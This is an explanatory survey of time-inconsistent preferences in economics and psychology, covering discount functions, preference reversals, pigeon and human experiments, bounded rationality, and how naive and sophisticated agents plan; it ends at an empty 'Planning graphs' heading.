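# Time-inconsistent preferences and bounded rationality as sources of apparent inconsistency in behaviour

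## What it means for choices to be inconsistent over time

Time inconsistency is a mismatch between what an agent plans to do at a later date and what it chooses when that date arrives. The agent can be a person, a firm or a laboratory pigeon, as long as it chooses among options whose consequences fall at different times. For example, a person might repeatedly put off saving until next month, or smoke again after a cigarette that was meant to be their last. Researchers disagree about the causes. An agent that drops a plan may want different things by then, may have planned badly, or may have learned something in the meantime.

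Experimenters usually study time inconsistency by offering a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the field by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), describes someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Suppose that thirty days pass and the person takes the $100. The amounts and dates have not changed, but the extra $10 is no longer enough to make the person wait another day.

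Strotz (1955) had already raised the question behind the example in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a man who picks the consumption plan that looks best today but remains free to reconsider it later, and asked whether the man would follow it. Strotz assumed that the man's expectations about his future desires and means all come true, which excludes unsurprising cases such as a saver who stops saving because she loses her job. He concluded that even when nothing unforeseen happens, the plan that is best today is usually one that its maker will not follow.

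### Why a constant discount rate keeps plans stable

An agent's preferences are a ranking of its options. Utility, written u, measures how good an outcome is for the agent when it comes. A discount function D(t) gives the weight of a reward at delay t relative to the same reward now, so D(0) = 1. An amount x at delay t is then worth D(t)u(x) to the agent today, and the agent picks the option whose rewards have the larger total value.

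D can fall as t grows for many reasons. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" only for preferring utility sooner rather than later, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will come. A single curve D may combine time preference with other reasons for discounting.

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed the form that became standard, exponential discounting, in which each period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, so that D(t) = δ^t, with δ normally between 0 and 1. On day 0, the $100 is worth δ^30 · u(100) and the $110 is worth δ^31 · u(110). Dividing both by δ^30 reduces the choice to comparing u(100) with δ · u(110), which is the same comparison the agent makes on day 30. The initial thirty-day delay doesn't affect the choice because the ratio of the two weights, D(t + d)/D(t) = δ^d, depends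 only on the interval d between the rewards.

If utility is proportional to dollars and the daily discount factor δ is 0.95, the $110 is worth $104.50, more than the $100, so the agent waits on both day 0 and day 30. If δ is 0.90, the $110 is worth $99, so the agent takes the $100 on both days. No single δ makes the agent wait on one day and take the $100 on the other. A constant rate has odd implications even for the impatient choice alone. Anyone who turns down $110 tomorrow for $100 today has a daily δ below about 0.91, and at that rate a dollar a year away is worth less than a trillionth of a cent.

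Strotz also proved the converse, that if an agent weighs rewards by their distance from the present, only a constant discount rate keeps its plans consistent. Suppose time is counted in whole days. On day 0, the weight of day 31 relative to day 30 is D(31)/D(30), and on day 30 it is D(1)/D(0). These ratios must be equal for the agent to rank rewards on the two days the same way both times, whatever the amounts. The same is true of every other pair of neighbouring days, so each extra day must multiply the weight by the same number, D(1), which gives D(t) = D(1)^t. In Strotz's example, a constant rate makes the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

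None of this shows that anyone discounts exponentially. Frederick and colleagues report that Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a sum. They attribute the model's success largely to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Exponential discounting with an unchanging δ combines several kinds of regularity, and an agent can satisfy some without the others. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated three of them by giving the agent a ranking for each date at which it might judge. Here (x, t+a) is a payment of x at date t+a, and ~ₜ means that the agent, judging at date t, is indifferent between two payments. The conditions below apply to all amounts x and y, all dates t and s, and all delays a and b.

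| Property | Date of judgement | Dates of the payments | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | stays fixed | both move equally | (x, t+a) ~ₜ (y, t+b) exactly when (x, s+a) ~ₜ (y, s+b) |
| Time invariance | moves | move along with it | (x, t+a) ~ₜ (y, t+b) exactly when (x, s+a) ~ₛ (y, s+b) |
| Time consistency | moves | stay fixed | (x, t+a) ~ₜ (y, t+b) exactly when (x, t+a) ~ₛ (y, t+b) |

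Delaying two rewards equally does not change how a stationary agent ranks them. A time-invariant agent judges rewards by how far they are from the present, and does so in the same way at every date. A time-consistent agent ranks two rewards with fixed dates the same way no matter when it is asked.

Any two of these properties imply the third. If an agent's preferences are time invariant, then (x, t+a) ~ₜ (y, t+b) holds exactly when (x, s+a) ~ₛ (y, s+b). If they are also stationary, then applying stationarity at date s shows that this holds exactly when (x, t+a) ~ₛ (y, t+b). The payment dates are the same as in the first comparison, and only the evaluation date has changed, from t to s, so the preferences are time consistent. The other two cases follow in the same way.

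In the dollar example, suppose a person answers three questions. The first, asked on day 0, is a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The second, also asked on day 0, is a choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. The third repeats the second question on day 30. Stationarity requires the same answer ($100 or $110) to the first and second questions, time consistency requires it for the second and third, and time invariance requires it for the first and third. Any two of these conditions therefore imply the other.

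An agent that lacks one of the properties must therefore lack at least one other, and each pair of failures has a natural example.

The person choosing between $100 and $110 violates stationarity and time consistency if she judges "now" and "tomorrow" on day 30 as she did on day 0. A discount rate that falls as the delay grows produces this pattern.

Strotz gives an example of preferences that violate stationarity and time invariance. The weight he gives to drinking champagne next September 26 might depend on how far off the date is, or on its being his birthday. Suppose that only the birthday matters, and that he prefers one glass on the 26th to two on the 27th. If both options came a week later, he would prefer the two glasses. His ranking therefore depends on the calendar date, but it does not change as September approaches, so he drinks what he planned to drink.

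A change in discount rate is enough to make an agent violate both time invariance and time consistency. In a footnote, Frederick and colleagues describe someone who discounts at a constant rate on each date, but at a different rate on the later one. Suppose δ is 0.95 on day 0 and 0.90 on day 30. On day 0 this person would wait for the $110 however soon or late the two payments were due, and on day 30 she would not wait in any of those cases. Her choices on each day, taken alone, fit exponential discounting, but on day 30 she abandons the plan she made on day 0.

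### Static and dynamic reversals

The term "preference reversal" covers two different observations about choices over time. In a static preference reversal, a person changes their ranking of two rewards within one sitting when both are delayed by the same additional time, which violates stationarity. In a dynamic preference reversal, a person ranks the same two dated rewards differently at a later sitting than at an earlier one, which violates time consistency. The term also names an unrelated effect in which people choose one lottery over another yet put a higher price on the one they turned down.

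Only the dynamic kind is a broken plan, but the static kind is much easier to collect, since the subjects need not come back. The reversal experiments that Frederick and colleagues cite, with people and with pigeons, all demonstrated static reversals. The reviewers remark on an implicit belief that the same subjects, brought back thirty days later, would take the $100. That belief needs time invariance. A subject's choice of $100 today reveals how she treats immediate money on day 0, and it predicts day 30 only if she will treat immediate money then as she treats it now. (Frederick and colleagues call this assumption "stationary discounting", an unlucky name, since it corresponds to Halevy's time invariance and not to his stationarity.)

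The assumption can fail in either direction. Halevy gives the example of a student who does not yet trust the experimenter. Offered money now or slightly more in a week, he takes the money now. Offered the same choice between four and five weeks from now, he chooses to wait, reasoning that if the payment is still available in four weeks, it will probably be there in five. His two answers are a static reversal, but four weeks later the payment is available and he waits as planned, so there is no dynamic reversal. The person whose daily factor slipped from 0.95 to 0.90 shows no static reversal in either session, but a dynamic one between them. Researchers who rely on a single session can therefore infer a dynamic reversal that never happens, or miss one that does. Halevy's classroom experiments found students of both kinds, and he writes that there is "no inconsistency per se" in a static reversal.

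### Bounded rationality and the causes of a changed plan

The agents so far have known what each reward would be worth to them and have compared the options without error. Herbert Simon thought this was too much to expect of any real organism. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* listed what the classical picture requires: definite pay-offs for every possible outcome, a complete ordering of those pay-offs, and either certainty about what follows from each action or definite probabilities. He found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity carry out such computations. He proposed replacing this ideal with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" for it in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Bounded rationality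 is choice limited by information, memory, attention or computation.

Bounded rationality need not lead to foolish choices. Simon illustrated this with chess. Sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking only for clearly winning positions and then checking the opponent's replies, he cut the number of lines to examine in two test positions to fewer than a hundred. The drawback of such a shortcut is that a player may revise her plan halfway through, even though her goal is still to win.

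The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk wrote in 1889 that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants, especially distant ones. In 1920, Arthur Pigou blamed neglect of the future on a defective "telescopic faculty". On their view, a person who neglects next year may care about it fully but fail to picture it clearly.

A plan can therefore change for at least three reasons, and the $100 taken on day 30 fits each of them.

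- **Changed preferences.** The passage of time alters the weights. On day 30 the $100 is immediate, immediacy counts for a lot with this person, and she now wants the money today more than she wants the extra ten dollars. This is the case that Strotz isolated with his proviso.
- **Limited thinking.** On day 0 she formed only a rough idea of what a day's wait would be like a month later, or did not work through what she would need the money for. By day 30 she estimates better, or at any rate differently, though what she cares about is the same.
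- **New information.** On day 29 an unexpected bill arrives, or she hears that the payer may default. An unforeseen change in what an option is worth to her, which economists call a taste shock, belongs here too, because she could not have allowed for its particular outcome when she chose.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Simon observed that the state of information can be treated as a feature of the decision-maker as easily as of the environment. A workable test is to attribute the fault to the person's thinking if more thought, using only the facts available on day 0, would have led to a different plan.

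Only a change in preferences involves a conflict between what a person wants at one date and what she wants at another. When new information is the cause, her choices look inconsistent only because the observer's record is incomplete. Her full plan was something like "take the $110 unless I badly need cash on day 30", and she followed it, but the observer recorded only the part about the $110. When limited thinking is the cause, she has revised her estimates while keeping the same aims. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even a real change of preference does not mean that a person holds contradictory preferences at a single moment. Strotz saw nothing plainly irrational in a person whose present preferences conflict with his later ones, as long as he takes the conflict into account when he plans.

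The direction in which choices reverse gives some evidence about the cause. Dean (2022), in *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, notes that a reversal could come from ordinary variation: someone who has just had a salad wants a burger today, and someone who will be busy tomorrow takes the shorter massage now. Such changes should go in both directions at random. In an experiment he cites, 60% of thirsty subjects chose juice immediately over twice as much five minutes later, but only 30% chose the smaller amount when both options were delayed by a further twenty minutes. Random shifts of taste do not easily explain this preference for the immediate reward. The result is much weaker evidence against limited thinking or lack of information, because people who picture the future imprecisely or doubt that they will be paid can also favour the immediate reward.

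## Discount functions that make preferences reverse

If a person's discount rate falls as the delay grows, her ranking of two rewards can change just because time has passed, and she may abandon a plan as a result. Anyone who knows her discount function can work out when the change will happen. Psychologists and economists mostly use two functions with this property, the hyperbolic and the quasi-hyperbolic. Both describe an agent who calculates without error and learns nothing new between making the plan and dropping it.

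### The hyperbola

The hyperbolic discount function is D(t) = 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Suppose that k is 1 per day and that utility is proportional to money, as in all the examples below. On day 0, a person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow values the $110 at 110/2 = $55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by another thirty days, the $100 is worth 100/31, about $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, about $3.44, so she prefers the $110. If she still discounts this way on day 30, she will take the $100 instead.

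The discount rate is the proportional speed at which D falls, −D′(t)/D(t). The slope of the hyperbola is D′(t) = −k/(1+kt)², so the rate is k/(1+kt). With k = 1, the rate falls from 1 per day at zero delay to 1/31 per day, about 3%, at a delay of thirty days. Under exponential discounting, the rate is −ln δ at every delay.

Whether a falling rate produces a reversal depends on the rewards. Let the smaller-sooner reward be x at delay t and the larger-later reward be y, due d days after it. The agent takes x when it is immediate but prefers y from a distance of t days if

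D(d) < x/y < D(t+d)/D(t).

For an exponential discounter both ends of this inequality equal δ^d, so no pair of amounts fits between them. If the ratio on the right rises with t, there is a gap, and some pair of amounts falls into it. For the hyperbola, the agent prefers the later reward when

t > xd/(y−x) − 1/k.

With $100, $110 and k = 1, the switch comes at nine days. A larger k moves it towards ten days but never past them, so even a ferociously impatient hyperbolic discounter will plan to wait for the $110 if both payments are more than ten days off. If k is below 0.1, she waits even when the $100 is immediate. (At k = 0.1 a dollar a year away is worth less than three cents, which is more believable than the trillionth of a cent that a constant rate required, though still hard to square with anyone who saves.)

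Ainslie (2015), in *The Cardinal Anomalies that Led to Behavioral Economics*, traces the hyperbola to Richard Herrnstein's 1961 finding that pigeons with two keys divided their pecks in proportion to how often each key delivered food. Chung and Herrnstein (1967) then found that relative pecking was inversely proportional to the delay between peck and food. This suggested that the value of a single delayed reward might also vary inversely with its delay. A strictly inverse relation would make immediate food infinitely valuable, and the 1 in the hyperbola's denominator prevents that.

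Ainslie drew a further consequence from the curve's long tail. Suppose that a person with k = 1 can have $60 now or $100 tomorrow, and will face the same choice once a week for seven weeks. If she considers only today's choice, she takes the $60, because $100 tomorrow is worth only $50 to her now. If she treats today's choice as settling all seven, the sooner payments are worth $79.36 in total and the later ones $80.02, so she waits. Bundling the choices makes no difference to an exponential discounter, because the ratio between the values of the two rewards is the same every week. Ainslie uses this to explain personal rules. Someone who sees today's lapse as a sign of what she will do every week has more reason to resist it.

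### The quasi-hyperbolic simplification

Phelps and Pollak (1968) introduced a simpler function in a study of how much each generation saves for the next, and Laibson (1997) applied it to one person's saving. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the current period a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. The step from now to the next period therefore costs a factor of βδ, and every later step costs only δ. The reversal condition becomes

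βδ^d < x/y < δ^d.

Take β = 0.7 and a daily δ of 0.999. A person choosing today between $100 now and $110 tomorrow values the $110 at 0.7 × 0.999 × 110, or about $76.90, so she takes the $100. If the payments are instead thirty and thirty-one days away, they are worth about $67.93 and $74.65 to her, so she plans to wait for the $110. She values a dollar a year away at about 49 cents, so the same two parameters can describe someone who takes the $100 today and also saves for retirement.

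The function is also mathematically convenient, because the weights fall at a constant rate from tomorrow onwards and economists can keep most of the methods they built for exponential discounting. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), a paper on formal models of decision-making, makes the same point but notes that an agent that foresees its own changes of mind is in effect playing a game against its later selves. Krusell and Smith found that this game has a continuum of equilibria in a standard growth model.

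The quasi-hyperbolic function puts all the change in the discount rate into a single step, so the modeller has to decide how long "now" lasts. It also rules out a reversal between two pairs of rewards when neither pair contains an immediate one. Yet Ainslie and Haendel (1983) reported people who preferred $50 in three months to $100 in nine, but not $50 in twelve months to $100 in eighteen. A hyperbolic function allows this pattern, but the quasi-hyperbolic function does so only if "now" lasts at least three months. Ainslie argues that the step function explains only reversals caused by emotional arousal, and explains those imperfectly.

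### The early experiments

In Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, six hungry pigeons chose between a green key, which gave 2 seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds, and a white key, which gave 4 seconds after a delay of D + 4 seconds. Over 320 sessions and eleven months, the experimenters varied D between 0.01 and 12 seconds, in increasing order for three birds and decreasing order for the others. Every bird chose the smaller reward when D was 0.01 seconds and switched to the larger one at some value of D between 0.01 and 8 seconds.

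If the value of food is proportional to its duration, the hyperbolic formula predicts a switch at 4 − 1/k seconds, which is below 4 for any k, so the result fits only loosely. When D returned to 0.01, four birds went back to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one on every trial. In Halevy's terms, those two violated time invariance, perhaps because months of waiting had taught them to wait.

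The human studies used the same logic with longer delays. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, gives an example from Green and colleagues (1994), who offered people $20 now or $50 in three months, then added a week to both delays. Adding equal delays consistently moved people towards the larger reward. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, shortened the delays instead, and 34 of their 36 subjects switched from the larger-later reward to the smaller-sooner one, too many for random changes of taste to explain.

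However, the pattern depends on the reward. Ainslie reports that people showed it when the reward was relief from a loud noise, but not when Logue and colleagues (1986) paid them small sums during a session. One likely reason is that people can't spend money in the middle of an experiment, so getting it a minute sooner doesn't let them enjoy it any sooner.

All of these experiments test stationarity, and none of them follows one pair of dated rewards as the dates approach.

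The early experiments that come closest to showing preference reversal are on commitment, in which an animal restricts its own later options. In Ainslie's *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974), pecking a key brought a small amount of food immediately, while not pecking brought a larger amount later. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it removed the option of immediate food. Three of the ten birds pecked this key consistently, and they stopped when it no longer had that effect. Rachlin and Green (1972) similarly found that pigeons always took a small amount of food immediately over a larger amount later, but chose a path that led only to the larger amount when they could choose far enough in advance.

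Here the earlier and later choices concern the same food in the same trial, so the birds really did change their ranking as the food came closer. But the change happened over seconds, and seven of Ainslie's ten birds never learned to commit themselves.

### Following one choice through time

The corresponding test with people takes weeks. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) asked people about the same dated rewards on several occasions. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants in one study chose by email on four successive Tuesdays. One choice in the first week was between £22 in three weeks and £23 in four, so by the last Tuesday the £22 was immediate. A random selection of participants received what they had chosen. *Prepared to wait*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the two studies had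 128 and 201 participants and that patience was as likely to rise as to fall.

With these amounts, the missing reversals count much more against the quasi-hyperbolic function than against the hyperbola. By the formula above, a hyperbolic discounter offered £22 or £23 switches when the £22 is 22 − 1/k weeks away. The switch falls within the three weeks of the study only if k is between about 0.045 and 0.053 per week. Anyone with a higher k always takes the £22, and anyone with a lower k always waits for the £23, so even a population of hyperbolic discounters might show few reversals. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a weekly δ close to 1, however, reverses whenever β is below about 0.96.

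Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, recorded people's plans and tracked what they did over several dates. Reversals and a demand for flexibility were both widespread, but neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could account for the behaviour. In Halevy's experiments, at least half of the subjects were time consistent.

### Predicting where the reversals fall

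The hyperbolic function predicts when a person's preferences will reverse. Once an experimenter has estimated her k, the formula gives the delay at which she should switch. Comparisons between groups provide some support for this prediction. Pope and colleagues (2019) found that smokers, who had higher values of k than non-smokers, needed both rewards to be further off before they chose the larger one, as the term −1/k implies.

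The hyperbolic prediction of reversals holds up less well for individuals. Kable and Glimcher (2010) compared choices with and without an extra sixty-day delay. When a person's fitted hyperbola implied a reversal, most people did not change their answer. Those who did were as likely to become less patient with the added delay as more patient.

These tests did not account for the magnitude effect, the tendency to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. This effect can make an exponential discounter's preferences reverse too. Suppose someone's daily discount factor is 0.89 for $100 and 0.90 for $110. She chooses $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which is worth $99 to her now. With thirty days added to both delays, she prefers the $110, because its present value is about 38% higher than that of the $100. Her choices violate stationarity even though she discounts each sum at a constant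 rate.

*In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, a pre-registered study by Glautier and colleagues (2022), allowed for this effect. Participants first answered 160 hypothetical questions, from which the researchers estimated separate discount rates for £820 and £1,000, using hyperbolic and exponential curves in turn. The software then generated new questions for each participant during the session, with delays set so that the fitted curves implied a larger-later choice in both questions of a pair, a smaller-sooner choice in both, or a reversal between the two.

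The 107 participants in the analysis mostly chose as expected when the curves implied the same choice both times. When the curves implied a reversal, most took the smaller reward both times, and very few reversed. This held for both the hyperbolic and the exponential questions.

People were more impatient than their earlier answers implied. Glautier and colleagues suspect that this was because the delays were longer in the second stage, averaging 54.4 months compared with 4.3 in the first. People may have reversed their preferences at shorter delays that nobody tested. Even so, a curve that needs refitting for longer delays is of little use for predicting when a particular person will abandon a plan. The sample was also narrow. The researchers had excluded 84 people whose exponential discount rate for the smaller sum was no higher than for the larger, so the exponential model could not produce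 a reversal for them.

Neither curve was clearly better. The hyperbolic curve predicted the second-stage answers better for 75 of the 107 participants, but an exponential curve with a single rate fitted the combined answers from both stages best.

### Fit and flexibility

A discount function can also fit well just because it is flexible. The usual statistical criteria guard against this by penalizing each free parameter, but two functions with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the range of curves they can produce. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, measures this flexibility directly. For every data set that an experiment could have produced, he calculates the probability that the model assigns to it when the parameters are chosen to fit it best. The penalty is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, so a model that can fit almost any data set receives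 a large penalty.

Cueva compared the exponential function with a two-parameter hyperbola, (1+γt)^(−α/γ), which becomes 1/(1+kt) when α and γ both equal k. He also tested the constant sensitivity function, e^(−(at)^b), whose discount rate falls with delay if b is below 1 and rises if b is above 1. It can therefore closely imitate a hyperbola or produce the opposite pattern. When Cueva simulated data from a hyperbola, two standard criteria based on the number of parameters picked the right function only 62% of the time. Cross-validation, which scores a model on data held back from the fitting, was right 58% of the time, and the method using his penalty was right over 99% of the time.

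He then reanalysed an experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues (2010), which measured 67 people's discounting at six delays from three months to four years.

| Function | Free parameters in D(t) | Fit (log-likelihood) | Flexibility penalty | Fit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 50.21 | 6.03 | 44.18 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 53.85 | 7.31 | 46.54 |
| Constant sensitivity | 2 | 54.15 | 8.25 | 45.90 |

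Constant sensitivity fits best, and the standard criteria select it. Without the penalty, the hyperbola leads by only 0.64 in log-likelihood, a likelihood ratio of about two to one. Its lead over the exponential function is larger, at about eleven to one.

However, Cueva fitted one curve to everybody's answers, and pooling can create a falling discount rate that no individual has. Suppose half of a group discounts by a factor of 0.5 a year and the other half by 0.9. The average weight is 0.70 after one year and 0.53 after two, so the group's discount factor rises from 0.70 in the first year to about 0.76 in the second, although every member discounts exponentially.

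Another difficulty with fitting each person separately is that many people's answers yield no curve to fit. *Functional Characterization of Choice-Implied Subjective Time in Intertemporal Financial Decisions* (2026) reconstructs individual discount curves without assuming a formula, using judgements at thirteen delays between a week and five years. Of 140 eligible respondents, 61 asked for the full future amount at every delay, so they did not discount at all, and another 19 gave answers that did not determine a falling curve, which left 60 respondents.

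A well-fitting hyperbola does not show that preferences gave the curve its shape. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a CESifo working paper, attributes the shape to mistakes in valuing delayed payments. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), a model with a randomly varying discount factor produces the same reversals as quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

The measured shape of the discount function also depends on the experimental design. Dohmen and colleagues, in another CESifo working paper, compared several designs on two representative samples, with real money at stake. The most common design produced the familiar falling discount rate, while others produced a constant or rising one. Taken together, the answers were intransitive, meaning that people preferred one dated payment to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third. No discount function can reproduce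 this pattern, because D(t)u(x) gives each dated payment a single value, and ranking payments by value always produces transitive preferences.

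## How an agent plans when its preferences will change

Knowing an agent's discount function exactly is not always enough to predict its behaviour, because its best choice today can depend on what it expects to choose later. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives her a utility of −1 now, exercising gives −16 one period later, and the benefits give 30 the period after that. At either decision she can instead go home, which has a utility of 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so before joining she values joining and then exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and prefers this to going home. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, and would rather go home.

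If she does not foresee this, she joins and never exercises. If she does foresee it, she knows that joining would only cost her the fee, so she stays out. If she can commit herself to the plan, she joins and exercises. The discount function and the pay-offs are the same in all three cases.

In 1955, Strotz described how people plan when their preferences will change. A person may fail to notice that they will change, and keep making plans that he then abandons. Someone who does notice has two strategies. He can precommit, binding himself now so that he cannot depart from the plan later. Or he can use consistent planning, ruling out every plan that he would later abandon and picking the best of the rest.

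### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Economists usually treat the agent at each date as a separate self that controls only its own choice. A naive agent wrongly expects its future selves to follow its present plan. At each date it finds the plan that looks best at that time, takes the first step, and then plans again. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts how its future selves will choose and picks the best action given those choices. It can do this by backward induction, working out what it would do at the last decision, using that to work out the one before, and so on back to the present.

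A partially naive agent knows that it will be biased but misjudges by how much. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, it has a true present-bias parameter β and expects its later selves to act on a different value, β̂. A fully sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, and a fully naive one has β̂ = 1. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) cites a survey by Stefano DellaVigna of evidence that most people are somewhere in between.

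A resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start. In Skalse and Abate's definition, it keeps weighing rewards by their distance from the starting date, however much time has passed. The definition doesn't explain why a person would exercise when she would now rather go home. A binding contract might make her do it, which would be Strotz's precommitment. A personal rule of the kind Ainslie describes might too, but then she exercises because she thinks more than one gym visit is at stake, so her present preferences favour exercising.

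These distinctions make no difference for an agent that discounts exponentially. Skalse and Abate prove this for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action yields a reward and moves the agent, perhaps randomly, to a new state. They show that with exponential discounting, the same ways of behaving count as optimal, resolute, naive and sophisticated. As in the $100 example, the agent's ranking of plans does not change as time passes, so the naive agent's new plan is as good as its old one and the sophisticated agent has no conflict to foresee.

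With any other discount function, the theorem gives no such guarantee, and "optimal" no longer has one clear meaning. The sophisticated agent's behaviour may not be unique. Suppose that a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 will choose tomorrow between 5 at once and 10 a day later. Tomorrow she will be indifferent, but today she values the 5 at 2.50 and the 10 at 3.33. She should accept an offer of 3 today instead if she expects to take the 5, and refuse it if she expects to wait for the 10. Either expectation is consistent with her preferences.

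### The same four numbers as costs and as rewards

Whether foresight helps depends on what the agent is tempted to do. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows this with a person who must do a task exactly once in four periods. In one version, she has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so she gives up 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of enjoyment, depending on which Saturday she chooses. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it can be ignored when comparing Saturdays. Let δ = 1 and β = 1/2, so that she counts everything after today at half its value.

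A time-consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film.

The sophisticated person, or sophisticate, reasons backward from the fourth Saturday, when she would have to write the report. On the third, she would wait, because a cost of 8 now is more than half of 13, or 6.5. On the second, she therefore knows that waiting means missing the best film, and since 5 is less than 6.5, she would write the report. On the first, waiting means a cost of 5 a week later, which counts as 2.5. That is less than 3, so she sees the first film and writes the report in week two.

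The naive person, or naif, also waits on the first Saturday, for the same reason. In week two, however, she expects to write the report in week three, and she puts it off again because half of 8 is less than 5. In week three, she puts it off once more because half of 13 is less than 8, and so she misses the film she most wanted to see.

In the other version, she has a coupon for one film, so the same four numbers are immediate rewards. The time-consistent person waits for the best film, worth 13. The naif plans to wait too, because half of 13 is more than the 3 or 5 she could have in the first two weeks, but in week three she takes the 8 over a discounted 6.5. The sophisticate knows that she would take the 8 in week three. In week two, she would therefore compare 5 now with 8 discounted to 4, and take the 5. In week one, she compares 3 now with that 5 discounted to 2.5, and takes the 3.

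| Agent | Immediate costs of 3, 5, 8, 13 | Immediate rewards of 3, 5, 8, 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | acts in period 1, pays 3 | acts in period 4, gets 13 |
| Sophisticated | acts in period 2, pays 5 | acts in period 1, gets 3 |
| Naive | acts in period 4, pays 13 | acts in period 3, gets 8 |

The sophisticate acts earlier than the naif in both versions, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that she never acts later in any one-off task of this kind. She expects less from her future selves than the naif does, so she sees less value in waiting. Her pessimism works against present bias when the cost is immediate and the bias makes people wait too long, but it makes the problem worse when the reward is immediate and the bias makes them act too soon.

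A sophisticate can even act too early. Suppose a paper earns her 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday, and that writing it means missing sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best in the long run, but a sophisticate with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday. She therefore writes it on Friday, earlier than someone with no bias would.

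Even a small bias can cause a large loss. O'Donoghue and Rabin measure the loss from the standpoint of an imaginary earlier period, in which the person weighs all later periods equally, and they cap any single reward or cost at X. When costs are immediate, the sophisticate's greatest possible loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. The naif's can come arbitrarily close to 2X for any β below 1, because she can postpone many times, though each postponement may add only a tiny loss. When rewards are immediate, it is the sophisticate who can lose up to 2X, through a long chain of forecasts like the one that ended with the worst film.

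These are worst cases, and O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against reading them too literally. A little uncertainty about one's future behaviour might break the sophisticate's chain of reasoning, and a naif might learn from experience that she procrastinates. They doubt that learning solves the problem, because people who know they are always too optimistic about finishing projects are still too optimistic about the current one.

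*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes how such learning could work if it did occur. The naif sees how her strategy turns out, uses that as her forecast, and revises the strategy. In the problems studied, she reaches the sophisticated strategy after a finite number of rounds. In the report example, it takes two. First she realises that she would otherwise miss the best film, so she resolves to write the report at once. Then she realises that she would write it in week two if she had not already done so, and that she can safely wait until then.

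Partial awareness does not always give an intermediate result. In the report example, with a true β of 0.5, someone who believes that hers is 0.6 behaves like the sophisticate, and someone who believes that it is 0.65 behaves like the complete naif. (At 0.62 she expects to delay until week three but no further, finds that prospect bad enough, and writes the report in week one, which is the best outcome of all.)

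### When foresight makes no difference

A naif and a sophisticate can also behave identically. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins offers both $100 next week or $110 in two weeks, with a chance to reconsider. With β and δ both at 0.95, both end up with the $100, though only the naif had expected to wait for the $110.

Suppose someone has savings of 100 to spend over three periods, with logarithmic utility, no interest, δ = 1 and β = 1/2. The naif spends 50 and plans to spend 25 in each of the remaining periods. In the second period, however, she spends 33.3 and leaves 16.7 for the third. The sophisticate foresees this overspending but spends the same amount in each period as the naif.

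The sophisticate knows that her next self will squander part of whatever she saves, which is a reason to save less. She also knows that her last self will go short, which is a reason to save more. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, show that which reason is stronger depends on θ when the utility of spending c is c^(1−θ)/(1−θ). A higher θ means that she minds uneven spending more. The sophisticate saves at least as large a share of her wealth as the naif if θ is 1 or more, and no larger a share if θ is 1 or less. When θ = 1, utility is logarithmic and the two save the same share, as Robert Pollak proved in 1968. In the three-period example, with θ = 2 the sophisticate saves 58.9% in the first period and the naif 58.6%. With θ = 0.5, the sophisticate saves 31.0% and the naif 33.3%.

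The shape of the discount function does not affect whether naive or sophisticated agents save more, provided that people spend a fixed share of their wealth at each age. Groneck and colleagues find that this result fails once the model includes risky wages or limits on borrowing.

### Planning graphs

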